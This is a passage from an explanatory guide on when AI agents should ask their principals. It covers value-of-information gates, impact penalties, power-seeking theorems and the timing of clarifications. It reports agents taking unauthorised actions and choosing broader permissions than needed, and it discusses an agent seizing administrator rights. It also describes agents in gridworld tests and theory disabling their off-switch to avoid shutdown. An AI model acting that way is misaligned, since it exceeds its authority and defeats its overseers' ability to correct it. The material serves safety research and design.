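| Games | 0.01 | 14.14 | 11.49 | 14.40 |
| Games | 0.05 | 9.07 | 7.84 | 8.30 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The procedure clearly beat the thresholds on games and flights and roughly tied with them on shopping. When the penalty for asking was close to zero, an agent that always used its full allowance of questions did slightly better than the procedure on the games. When the penalty was higher in the shopping task, asking nothing worked best. The procedure's advantage is that it came close to the best result in each row without tuning, while the best alternative changed from row to row.

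Two games show why the value-of-information agent beat the thresholds. An agent with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, although it had already settled on the right animal by the eighth, when the value-of-information agent stopped. In a diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth and changed its diagnosis. The threshold is the same for both tasks, but raising the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points is worth 0.05 in the animal game and 0.5 in the diagnosis.

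The procedure did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. In a separate set of games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by 0.34 points when the penalty was 0.01 and by 1.36 when it was 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10, it fell 0.90 points behind. At 0.20, an agent that asked nothing scored 0, while the procedure scored −0.96, presumably because the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

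The tests were also favourable in that Dong and colleagues supplied the possible actions and the exact reward for each result. An agent deciding whether to build a tool usually has to estimate both.

### A test in customer service

A test published in October 2026 gave a worse result. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted the method into a gate, a check that a question must pass before the agent sends it. They tested it with eight models on retail, airline and telecom support and on a version of the shopping task. A language model played the customer.

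Agents that could ask freely earned an average reward of 49.4 out of 100, with an attention burden of 29.5 on a scale that weights hard-to-read or avoidable questions more heavily. With the gate, the reward fell to 47.4 and the attention burden rose to 30.7. On the three GPT models, agents asked slightly more questions with the gate (3.4 per session, compared with 3.1), although it was meant to remove poor ones.

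Part of the explanation is that the gate didn't consider what a better interpretation of the customer's needs would be worth. The model listed up to five interpretations, and the gate passed a question if the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely one by more than about 0.27. In the contract example, such a gate would treat the question about future contracts the same way before using either tool, although the answer is worth $6 before one tool and $111 before the other.

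The model's value estimates were also poor. Among the questions the gate approved, they did not correlate with the values assigned by a separate model that had been checked against human judges. Most estimates were above the threshold, so the gate rejected only 18% of the drafts it reviewed. In the support tasks, the agent could send a question even if the gate still rejected it after two revisions.

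Zhang and colleagues then enforced the gate strictly and tried higher thresholds on the three GPT models. Questions fell from 3.4 per session to 1.7 with one threshold and 0.4 with the other. But agents with a simple limit on the number of questions earned 4.2 and 3.0 points more at the same attention cost. In another follow-up, two groups of agents had the same question limit, and one also had the gate. Both groups asked equally often, but the one with the gate asked less valuable questions and earned 4.6 points less at equal cost. The models therefore chose better questions without these estimates.

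Zhang and colleagues note that this tests their own adaptation, not the original method in its original setting. Adding rewards would bring the gate closer to the original, but someone would have to supply them. A customer service agent has no set figure for how bad it is to give a customer the wrong replacement, so the model would have to invent one, and the decision to ask would be only as reliable as that figure.

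Both versions also look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose the $250 tool pays off only if more contracts are coming and they have the same layout as the first 20. The agent gives each condition an independent 35% chance of being true. A "yes" about one raises the chance that both are true to only 35%, below the 40% needed to build the tool. Neither answer alone can change the decision, so a one-step calculation gives each question a value of zero.

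Asking both questions is still worthwhile. There is a 12% chance that both answers are "yes" and the principal gains $338, so the average gain is about $41 before the cost of asking. If the agent asks the second question only after a "yes" to the first, it spends an average of $13.50 on questions, for a net gain of about $28. The agent could also put both questions in one message. Neither group of researchers measured how much this limitation affected their results.

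An agent considering a costly detour may find this calculation easier than a customer service agent would, because many of the stakes are prices it can look up or estimate. It should use those prices for the stakes and the model's own guess only for the probability. A rough guess can be enough when the possible loss is much larger than the cost of asking, as the contract example shows.

### Finding out alone

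An agent may be able to get the answer without asking anyone, for instance by searching the principal's files for a delivery schedule. Searching uses computation but not the principal's attention, so it is often worth trying first.

Suppose a search costs s and has a probability q of settling the matter, and otherwise reveals nothing. The agent should search before it asks if

s < q × min(value of the answer, cost of asking).

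If the answer is worth more than the question costs, the agent would otherwise ask, so a successful search saves the cost of asking. If the answer is worth less, the agent wouldn't ask, so a successful search gains the value of the answer. Consider a search that costs $2 and has a 30% chance of success. For the $250 tool, its expected benefit is $3, which exceeds its cost, so the agent should search. For the $40 tool, the expected benefit is only $1.80, so the agent should neither search nor ask. If the first search for information about the $250 tool fails and the next has only a 10% chance of success, the expected benefit drops to $1, and the agent should ask instead of searching again.

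In practice, agents often keep searching beyond that point. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built a test called DiscoBench from 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese. Each question takes several steps to answer, and they made one to three of those steps ambiguous. At each step the agent can search the web, ask a simulated user or give an answer.

One question concerns a game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games that "won an award". Two of the studio's games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and further searching can't show which one the user means. If the agent asks, the user remembers the name of the award, and one more search identifies the game. If the agent instead picks the wrong game, it can still find a publisher and carry on with no sign of the mistake.

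Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous steps that all nine reached. They defined heavy searching as running more than three searches without asking a question.

| Behaviour | Average success rate | Share of steps, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% | 23–55% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% | 19–52% |
| Guessed after heavy searching | 51.9% | 16–53% |

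Agents that searched heavily and then guessed did no better than those that guessed early. Tao and colleagues suggest that the heavy searchers had often noticed several possible answers but didn't ask the user to choose between them. The steps where agents searched the most may also have been harder, so the table doesn't prove that extra searching made the guesses worse.

The 93% success rate is probably higher than asking would achieve with real people. Tao and colleagues chose ambiguities that a single clue from the user could resolve, and the simulated user always had that clue. A principal may not know whether more contracts are coming, in which case asking will not help.

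The models were better at wording questions than at detecting when one was needed. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 95% of them addressed the right ambiguity. When the prompt warned the agents about possible ambiguity, their average score on a combined measure of detection rose from 45% to 65%. The share of research questions they answered correctly rose only from 29% to 34%, so better detection solved only part of the problem.

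An agent can search for facts instead of asking for them, but it still needs permission to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An agent that finds a delivery schedule for 400 contracts still has to ask before spending $250 if that is more than the principal has authorised.

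## Accounting for access, tools and compute that outlast the task

A spending limit doesn't catch a detour that costs nothing. Suppose some of the 20 contracts sit in a restricted folder. The agent could ask for access to them, or it could use an account it already controls to give itself administrator rights over the company's whole document store. Both are free, but unless someone removes the administrator rights, the agent, or anyone who takes over its account, could still read and delete everything in the store next year.

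If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each month that someone misuses the rights, and misuse would cost the company $50,000, the rights cost an average of $50 a month. That is $600 a year, more than twice the price of the expensive extraction tool. A $5-a-month server costs less, at $60 a year if nobody cancels it, but while it runs it may hold copies of the contracts and need security updates.

The principal may not notice any of this, because the task went well. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it harmful success when an agent does what the user asked but also causes unintended harm, for instance by weakening access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured something similar with 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Agents took unauthorised actions, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8%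 of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

### Instrumental convergence

Access, money and computing power are useful for almost any task, so an agent may have a reason to gather them whatever its principal has asked for. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have a "drive" to acquire resources, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

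In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to that last step. Power may help with most goals, but agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the others for one of them. Most office workers don't borrow a colleague's password, even when it would help them finish a report sooner.

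### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

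They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the part it gets for being in s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The fraction at the front converts a total into an average per step.

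Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and must choose between a path to one final state and a path to a choice of two. If the three final states have different rewards, the best of them lies on the second path in two-thirds of the ways of assigning those rewards. The theorem that Turner and colleagues prove is more general. When one set of options contains a copy of another, the larger set is optimal at least as often across all the ways of reassigning any reward function's values among the states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions an optimal agent of this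 kind would avoid it.

This result applies to optimal policies in finite worlds, and trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It also counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, although designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also describe a world in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

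Philosophers have raised further doubts. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

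An agent with 20 contracts to read has no such chance, so the theorem gives little reason to expect it to hoard servers. The argument is still a useful guide to what needs checking. Administrator rights would make nearly any task easier, so an agent can almost always find a reason to want them, and that reason is poor evidence that the principal would agree to grant them.

### FORTIS

Agents often choose broader skills and tools than they need, at least when choosing from a list. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests involving email, online shopping and computer files. Each area had 20 skills and about 60 tools, which the researchers ranked on five levels, from viewing only to administrative control. The researchers gave the models ordinary descriptions of the skills and tools but not their ranks. Many requests could be met with either a narrow option or a broader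 one, and the broader one often needed fewer details, such as a folder name.

In one part of the test, the models chose a skill for each of 600 requests. In the other, they received a skill with its full instructions and chose tools for 1,543 requests. A model failed if it chose more than the request needed or gave no usable answer.

| Choice | Kind of request | Failure rate, lowest and highest model |
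|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nearly explicit about the access needed | 3.3–16.7% |
| Skill | Worded more broadly than the task required | 75.3–87.3% |
| Tools | Straightforward | 4.5–50.9% |
| Tools | A broader tool needed fewer details | 75.0–97.8% |
| Tools | Close to the limit stated in the instructions | 71.1–96.0% |

Over all requests, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rate when choosing skills (35.5%), and Qwen 3.6-Max had the lowest when choosing tools (45.2%). Larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting.

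The figures for tools probably overstate the problem. Li, Yu and colleagues counted any tool outside their reference set as excessive, even if it was no more powerful than the tools in the set. The models only named skills and tools, without using them. When choosing a skill, they had no instruction to pick the narrowest one. Convenience is enough to explain the results, without any drive for power.

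The failures near a stated limit are harder to excuse, because the instructions specified where the skill's permissions ended. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce such limits. A hard cap enforces a limit on spending, and access needs an equivalent, such as an account that can open only the folder with the contracts.

### Impact penalties and baselines

Enforcement works for limits that someone has thought of in advance. Reinforcement learning researchers have looked for a more general method that makes an agent avoid side effects nobody listed. Their main idea is an impact penalty, which they subtract from the agent's reward for changing what can be done in its environment:

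total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state).

The weight β sets how much impact matters compared with the task. The designer also has to choose a baseline and a way to measure distance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares:

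- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. With this baseline, the agent also pays for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, it took a dish off the belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work. For instance, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.
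- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent pays for each change once, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact right after that action. By the time it breaks, the baseline already has the vase on the belt, so the comparison misses the damage. The usual correction is to simulate doing nothing for a while, both with and without the latest action, and compare the outcomes.

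### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by how many states the agent has made harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and max means that it takes the best route. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

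The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

penalty = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point with each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it later. An older type of penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. The agent can't do that after either route, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both routes therefore incur the full penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

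A score of 0 means the agent pushed the box into the corner, and 1 means it took the safe route. Agents with no penalty or the older penalty scored 0. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1, averaged over 20 training runs, because pushing the box into a corner puts more states out of reach and so incurs a larger penalty.

The maximum in the formula replaces every negative number with zero, so making a state easier to reach adds no penalty. An agent can therefore gather any number of tools and permissions without being penalized for the gain.

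### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise gains as well. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn towards that goal if it took action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these figures compared with doing nothing:

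penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Q_i(s, nothing).

The vertical bars make both losses and gains count as positive. Dividing by the sum of the Q-values makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. The weight λ has the same function as β.

Penalizing gains in what an agent can do, as well as losses, discourages it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut down can't do anything afterwards, so avoiding shutdown increases what it can do. If only losses were penalized, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. Unlike the deterrent in the off-switch game, this one doesn't depend on the agent being unsure what people want.

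Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, with λ at 0.67 and 30 randomly chosen auxiliary goals. Each tested for a particular side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling the agent's off-switch. Attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an agent with no penalty in two. A version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only losses passed all but the off-switch test.

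The off-switch test also shows why the agent has to look more than one step ahead. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch was worth 250 to an auxiliary goal of staying on. Doing nothing for one step was worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. A one-step comparison gave a penalty of 1 instead of 250, and the agent disabled the switch. An agent could make the same mistake with administrator rights by reasoning that taking them now changes little because it could take them a minute later.

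### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want something else done later in the same place. They reward the agent for leaving possible future tasks within reach:

extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × V_i(s).

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V_i(s) is E[γ^N], where N is now the number of steps task i would take from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

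In this form the agent gets a bonus for acquiring things. Acquiring a tool that cuts a future task from 20 steps to 5 raises V_i from 0.82 to 0.95 (with γ at 0.99). The agent also has a reason to take the customer's dish, since some future task may involve it.

The full method adds a baseline. It imagines a second agent that has done nothing so far, and gives credit for a future task only when both agents would have finished it:

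V_i = E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N′ is the number of steps for the agent that did nothing. With the tool, N is 5 but N′ is still 20, so V_i stays at 0.82 and the agent gains nothing from having the tool. If it breaks something and the task now takes 40 steps, V_i falls to 0.67. In worlds without chance events this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so it also ignores accumulation.

In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, agents with no extra reward and agents rewarded only for being able to return to the start each caused two side effects per round. The future-task agent caused none, and a neural network that approximated the calculation caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, so it is far from being able to handle a company's computer systems.

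### Scoring a tool, a server and administrator rights

An example with invented numbers shows how the methods differ for the agent with the 20 contracts. The agent can build an extraction tool, rent a server and leave it running, or take administrator rights for free. The first four rows show how well it could achieve four other goals after each choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. For relative reachability, each number stands for the reachability of a state in which the agent has achieved that goal.

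| | Do nothing | Build tool | Leave server running | Take administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another batch of contracts | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Edit the company's records | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Run long calculations | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Buy something else from the budget | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
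| Attainable utility penalty, before λ | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Relative reachability penalizes the agent only for the money it spends, so it slightly discourages the tool but doesn't discourage the administrator rights at all, even though they are the biggest risk to the principal.

Attainable utility preservation gives the rights the highest penalty. For the tool, the changes of 0.40 and 0.20 add up to 0.60, and dividing that by the 1.50 in the "do nothing" column gives a penalty of 0.40. The server gets the same penalty. The principal would probably be glad to have the tool and annoyed to find the server, but the formula measures only the increase in what the agent can do.

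The score also depends on what happens to the tool afterwards. If the agent hands it to the principal and keeps no access, the agent's ability to read contracts returns to 0.50 and the penalty falls to 0.13.

### Objections and replies

The weight λ is difficult to set. Suppose the tool and the administrator rights would each add 0.20 to the task reward. The agent builds the tool if λ is below 0.5 and takes the rights if λ is below 0.25, so only a λ between those values gives the result the principal wants. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. This is cautious, but it fails if the first useful plan is the harmful one, for instance if the agent can open the restricted folder only by taking administrator rights. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight in their 2018 experiments using a hidden score for what the designers really wanted,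 but nobody has such a score for a real task.

The result also depends on which auxiliary goals are used. Without "edit the company's records", the penalty for administrator rights in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.29, below the penalty for the tool, which rises slightly to 0.43. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough in one of their gridworlds, which suggests that the choice may matter less than it seems. But their worlds had few squares and objects, and a random goal for an office agent may have nothing to do with who can edit the records. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of goals related to the task would work in more complicated settings.

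Some offsetting is desirable, which makes it harder to rule out than the earlier vase example suggests. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. A baseline that starts from the beginning of the task gives it a reason to do so.

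As with the open door, the agent should shut down a rented server when the job is finished, but it shouldn't delete the results. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the baseline from the beginning of the task and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that people asked for. In the vase example, the agent would earn its reward for as long as the vase was intact, rather than only once, for picking it up.

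Sub-agents create another loophole because the penalty measures only what the main agent can do. If that agent sets up a second one with its own account and server, the second agent can gather resources while the first one's abilities hardly change. One fix is to count everything a sub-agent acquires as the main agent's, much as OpenAI applies one scope to an agent and those it delegates to. That works when the software records every sub-agent, but a formula based only on the main agent's abilities won't detect them.

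Finally, penalising gains discourages useful preparation. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that penalising every change can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only losses does. This is probably the most serious objection for an agent that takes detours to increase what it can do.

### Using the score to decide when to ask

An agent could use the same score to decide when to ask, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Krakovna and colleagues mention a 2018 precedent by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, in which an agent may change some features of its environment freely but asks its supervisor about changing others.

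The main advantage is that a false alarm costs less. In the contract example, a penalty that wrongly stopped the agent from building the $40 tool would cost the principal $268 on average, while an unnecessary question would cost $10. A question also helps in the case where the formula fails, because the principal can easily say that they want the tool but not the server.

A high score alone doesn't mean the agent should ask. Suppose the administrator rights would save $15 of work. There is a 90% chance that the principal wouldn't mind and a 10% chance that taking them would do $500 of harm. Without an answer, the agent should leave the rights alone, since taking them would lose the principal $36.50 on average. By the formula for the value of information, an answer is worth the smaller of 0.9 × $15 and 0.1 × $500, which is $13.50. A question costs only $10, so the agent should ask.

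If the rights would save only $5, the answer is worth $4.50, and the agent should neither acquire them nor ask. The score measures how much an acquisition could change, not how much the agent needs it. When the score is high, the agent should therefore first look for something narrower, such as permission to read one folder. All this assumes the agent is free to decide. OpenAI's Model Spec requires explicit authorisation for acquiring resources, so an agent following it would have to ask or do without.

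What the agent asks about also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the agent in the example would ask about the administrator rights but not the server. At 0.3, it would also ask about the server and the tool. An agent could still rent ten small servers without asking if each scored below the threshold. To prevent this, it should score everything it has acquired since the task began as a single total. The stepwise baseline is a poor choice here because it resets after every action.

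### Impact measures for language-model agents

These methods were hard to apply outside gridworlds because they need a Q-value or reachability value for every goal or state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers. An overseer can be a smaller model, a simple rule or anything else that scores an action. For example, one overseer might rate whether an action stays within the scope of the task, and another whether it is safe.

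The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of the options is always a cautious baseline, such as deferring or doing nothing. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × Σ |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the baseline|.

When λ is large enough, the agent always picks the baseline. If the baseline is to defer to a person, the penalty works much like a trigger for asking.

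Overman and Bayati also adjust λ during use, which answers part of the objection about scaling. After each action,

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of bad outcomes the principal will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each good one lowers it by 0.005. The two balance at one bad outcome in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes converges to the target or below, even if the situations are chosen to be difficult. In tests on software problems and text-based games, the actual rates were close to the targets, including when the agent was deliberately misaligned and stronger than its overseers.

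The method requires feedback soon after each action on whether the outcome was bad. A failed test can provide that for a software change, but a forgotten credential may do no harm until a thief finds it a year later. A guarantee about the average is also of little use if the one bad outcome in 20 is the loss of a document store.

The overseers' independence from the agent is probably valuable in itself. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models often recognise a dangerous command when asked about it directly, yet miss the danger or run the command anyway during a task. Their system rewrote the agent's proposed steps as a more abstract description, which a separate verifier then judged. The full system reduced risky actions by 55.3% compared with agents given only an ordinary prompt. An agent that scores its own acquisitions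 during a task may similarly overlook risks it would recognise if asked directly.

### A checklist for acquisitions

An agent can't calculate attainable utility for a real company, but it can ask itself four questions before it acquires anything, even something free. If every answer is no, price alone is a good enough basis for deciding whether to ask the principal. A yes isn't always a reason to ask, since some acquisitions, such as an extraction tool, are meant to last. But after a yes, the agent should look for a version that ends with the task. If there isn't one, it should weigh the lasting effects along with the price when it decides whether to ask.

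- **Does it persist?** A server, a scheduled job or a saved password is still there when the task is over. The agent should give it an end date, or else count its running costs for as long as it is likely to exist.
- **Does it widen access?** The agent should compare what the new permission allows with what the task needs. Reading one folder is enough for 20 contracts, and the right to delete files adds only risk.
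- **Does it create obligations?** A subscription renews, a server needs updates, and an agreement with a supplier binds the principal. When the DN42 agent applied to join the network, it was also committing its principal to that community's customs on scanning.
- **Does someone need to undo it?** If so, the agent should know who will do it and whether they can. It can usually shut down a server that it started, but it may need an administrator to remove its rights, and that person has to know that the rights exist.

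## Choosing when to ask and what to say

An agent that has decided to ask can still ask too late. In the contract example, finding out whether 400 more contracts are coming is worth $111 before the agent starts on the $250 tool, but only $61 after it has spent $100. At that point, if no more contracts are coming, finishing the tool would cost another $150 and save an average of only $28 on the 20 contracts in hand. A "no" would therefore prevent a loss of $122 instead of $222, and there is a 50% chance of a "no".

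The missing $50 is half of the $100 because there was a 50% chance that the agent was wasting the money. The value falls by 50 cents for each additional dollar the agent spends.

| Already spent on the tool | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| $0 | $111 |
| $50 | $86 |
| $100 | $61 |
| $150 | $36 |
| $200 | $11 |

If a question costs $10, it stops being worth asking once the agent has spent about $200. An agent that should have asked at the start can reach a point where, by this calculation, it should no longer ask. So the principal also needs a spending limit that applies regardless of the calculation.

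The best time to ask is normally after the agent has a plan with a cost estimate and before its first large expense. If it asks as soon as the task arrives, before looking at the contracts, it can't say what the tool would cost or how likely it is to work, and the principal can't judge a proposal without those figures. Working them out usually takes little effort.

### Supplying missing information at different times

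An agent that asks late may also have built on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much a late answer still helps. They gave agents 84 tasks with a detail missing and supplied the detail partway through. The missing detail was part of the goal (such as the format of the result), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (which records to include) or background context.

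They first measured how many steps each model needed with full instructions. In later runs, they supplied the missing detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number, in a message worded like an afterthought from the user. For comparison, they never supplied it in some runs. The experiment included over 6,000 runs with four models, one of which attempted only one of the three sets of tasks.

The table gives the main results for MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

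| Missing detail | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
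| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file, but the models produced a different format by default. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to throw away three to five steps. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

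These runs lasted only 6 to 20 steps, so "10%" means after the first step or two. The goal figures also come from only 18 pairings of a model with a task. About 14 succeeded when the agent received the goal at 10%, and 9 when it received the goal at 30%.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent can wait until about halfway through a task to ask about inputs. The MCP-Atlas results hardly support this, since the difference between 0.36 at the halfway point and 0.33 with no clarification amounts to about one pairing in 28. The SWE-Bench Pro results support it better, with 0.79 at the halfway point and 0.63 with no clarification.

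The paper's abstract also claims that asking for any type of clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking, which conflicts with its results. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents succeeded in 68% of cases when they received a missing constraint 90% of the way through the task, compared with 56% when they never received it. Late clarification of goals and inputs also helped on that benchmark. On MCP-Atlas, late clarification of inputs did worse than none, but the gap is small enough to be chance. An agent that realises late that it has misunderstood the task should usually still ask.

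The third set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. The models did so badly on it, even with full instructions, that the timing of the answer made little difference to success, though it did affect wasted effort. When the answer came at 90%, about 22% of the earlier steps were ones the model hadn't needed with full instructions, compared with none at 10%. Some of those extra steps may have taught the agent something useful, so this figure is an upper limit on the waste.

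Gulati and colleagues then ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which three models could ask questions at any point. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, but GPT-5.2 asked in only 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often didn't guarantee better results. Newer models have since replaced all three.

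These experiments can't show when to ask about a detour. The injected answers were free, immediate and always correct, and they supplied facts, whereas a principal may need to refuse permission. Gulati and colleagues also didn't count money spent when they measured success, so an agent that bought a useless $250 tool and then read the contracts correctly would have counted as a success. They measured progress and wasted effort in steps, but an agent can commit its whole budget in a single step, as the DN42 agent nearly did when it started its servers. An agent considering a detour should decide when to ask based on how much money it is about to commit, even if it has barely started the task.

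### The burden of a question

Asking early can easily turn into asking too often. In the October 2026 study that also tested a value-of-information gate, Zhang and colleagues measured the burden of each question by its content as well as counting it:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10).

A language model rates how easy each question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and how much it was worth asking, from 0 to 10. A question gets a high value only if the agent needs the answer and can't find it in the conversation or look it up, and the user can supply it. A question rated 16 for readability and 8 for value gets a penalty of 1.4 units. If the agent asked how many contracts were in the folder when it could count them itself, the question might score 18 for readability but only 2 for value, and the penalty would be 1.9 units.

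To check the formula, two people compared 120 pairs of conversations. When both conversations in a pair had the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, leaving out ties. The value rating alone predicted their choice 74% of the time, while the number of words in the questions predicted it 57% of the time, little better than chance. Pointless questions therefore seem more tiring than long ones. However, the two people were reading other people's conversations, and the conversations in each pair differed little in readability, so the study could easily have missed an effect of hard-to-read questions.

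Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions agents could ask in customer service and shopping tasks. The table compares each limit with unlimited asking, averaged over eight models. The last column shows only the reward that agents gained by asking, because they could earn much of the total without asking.

| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost, out of 100 | Gain from asking that remained |
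|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Telling agents to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the attention their questions required by only 16%. Questions beyond a limit of three earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions.

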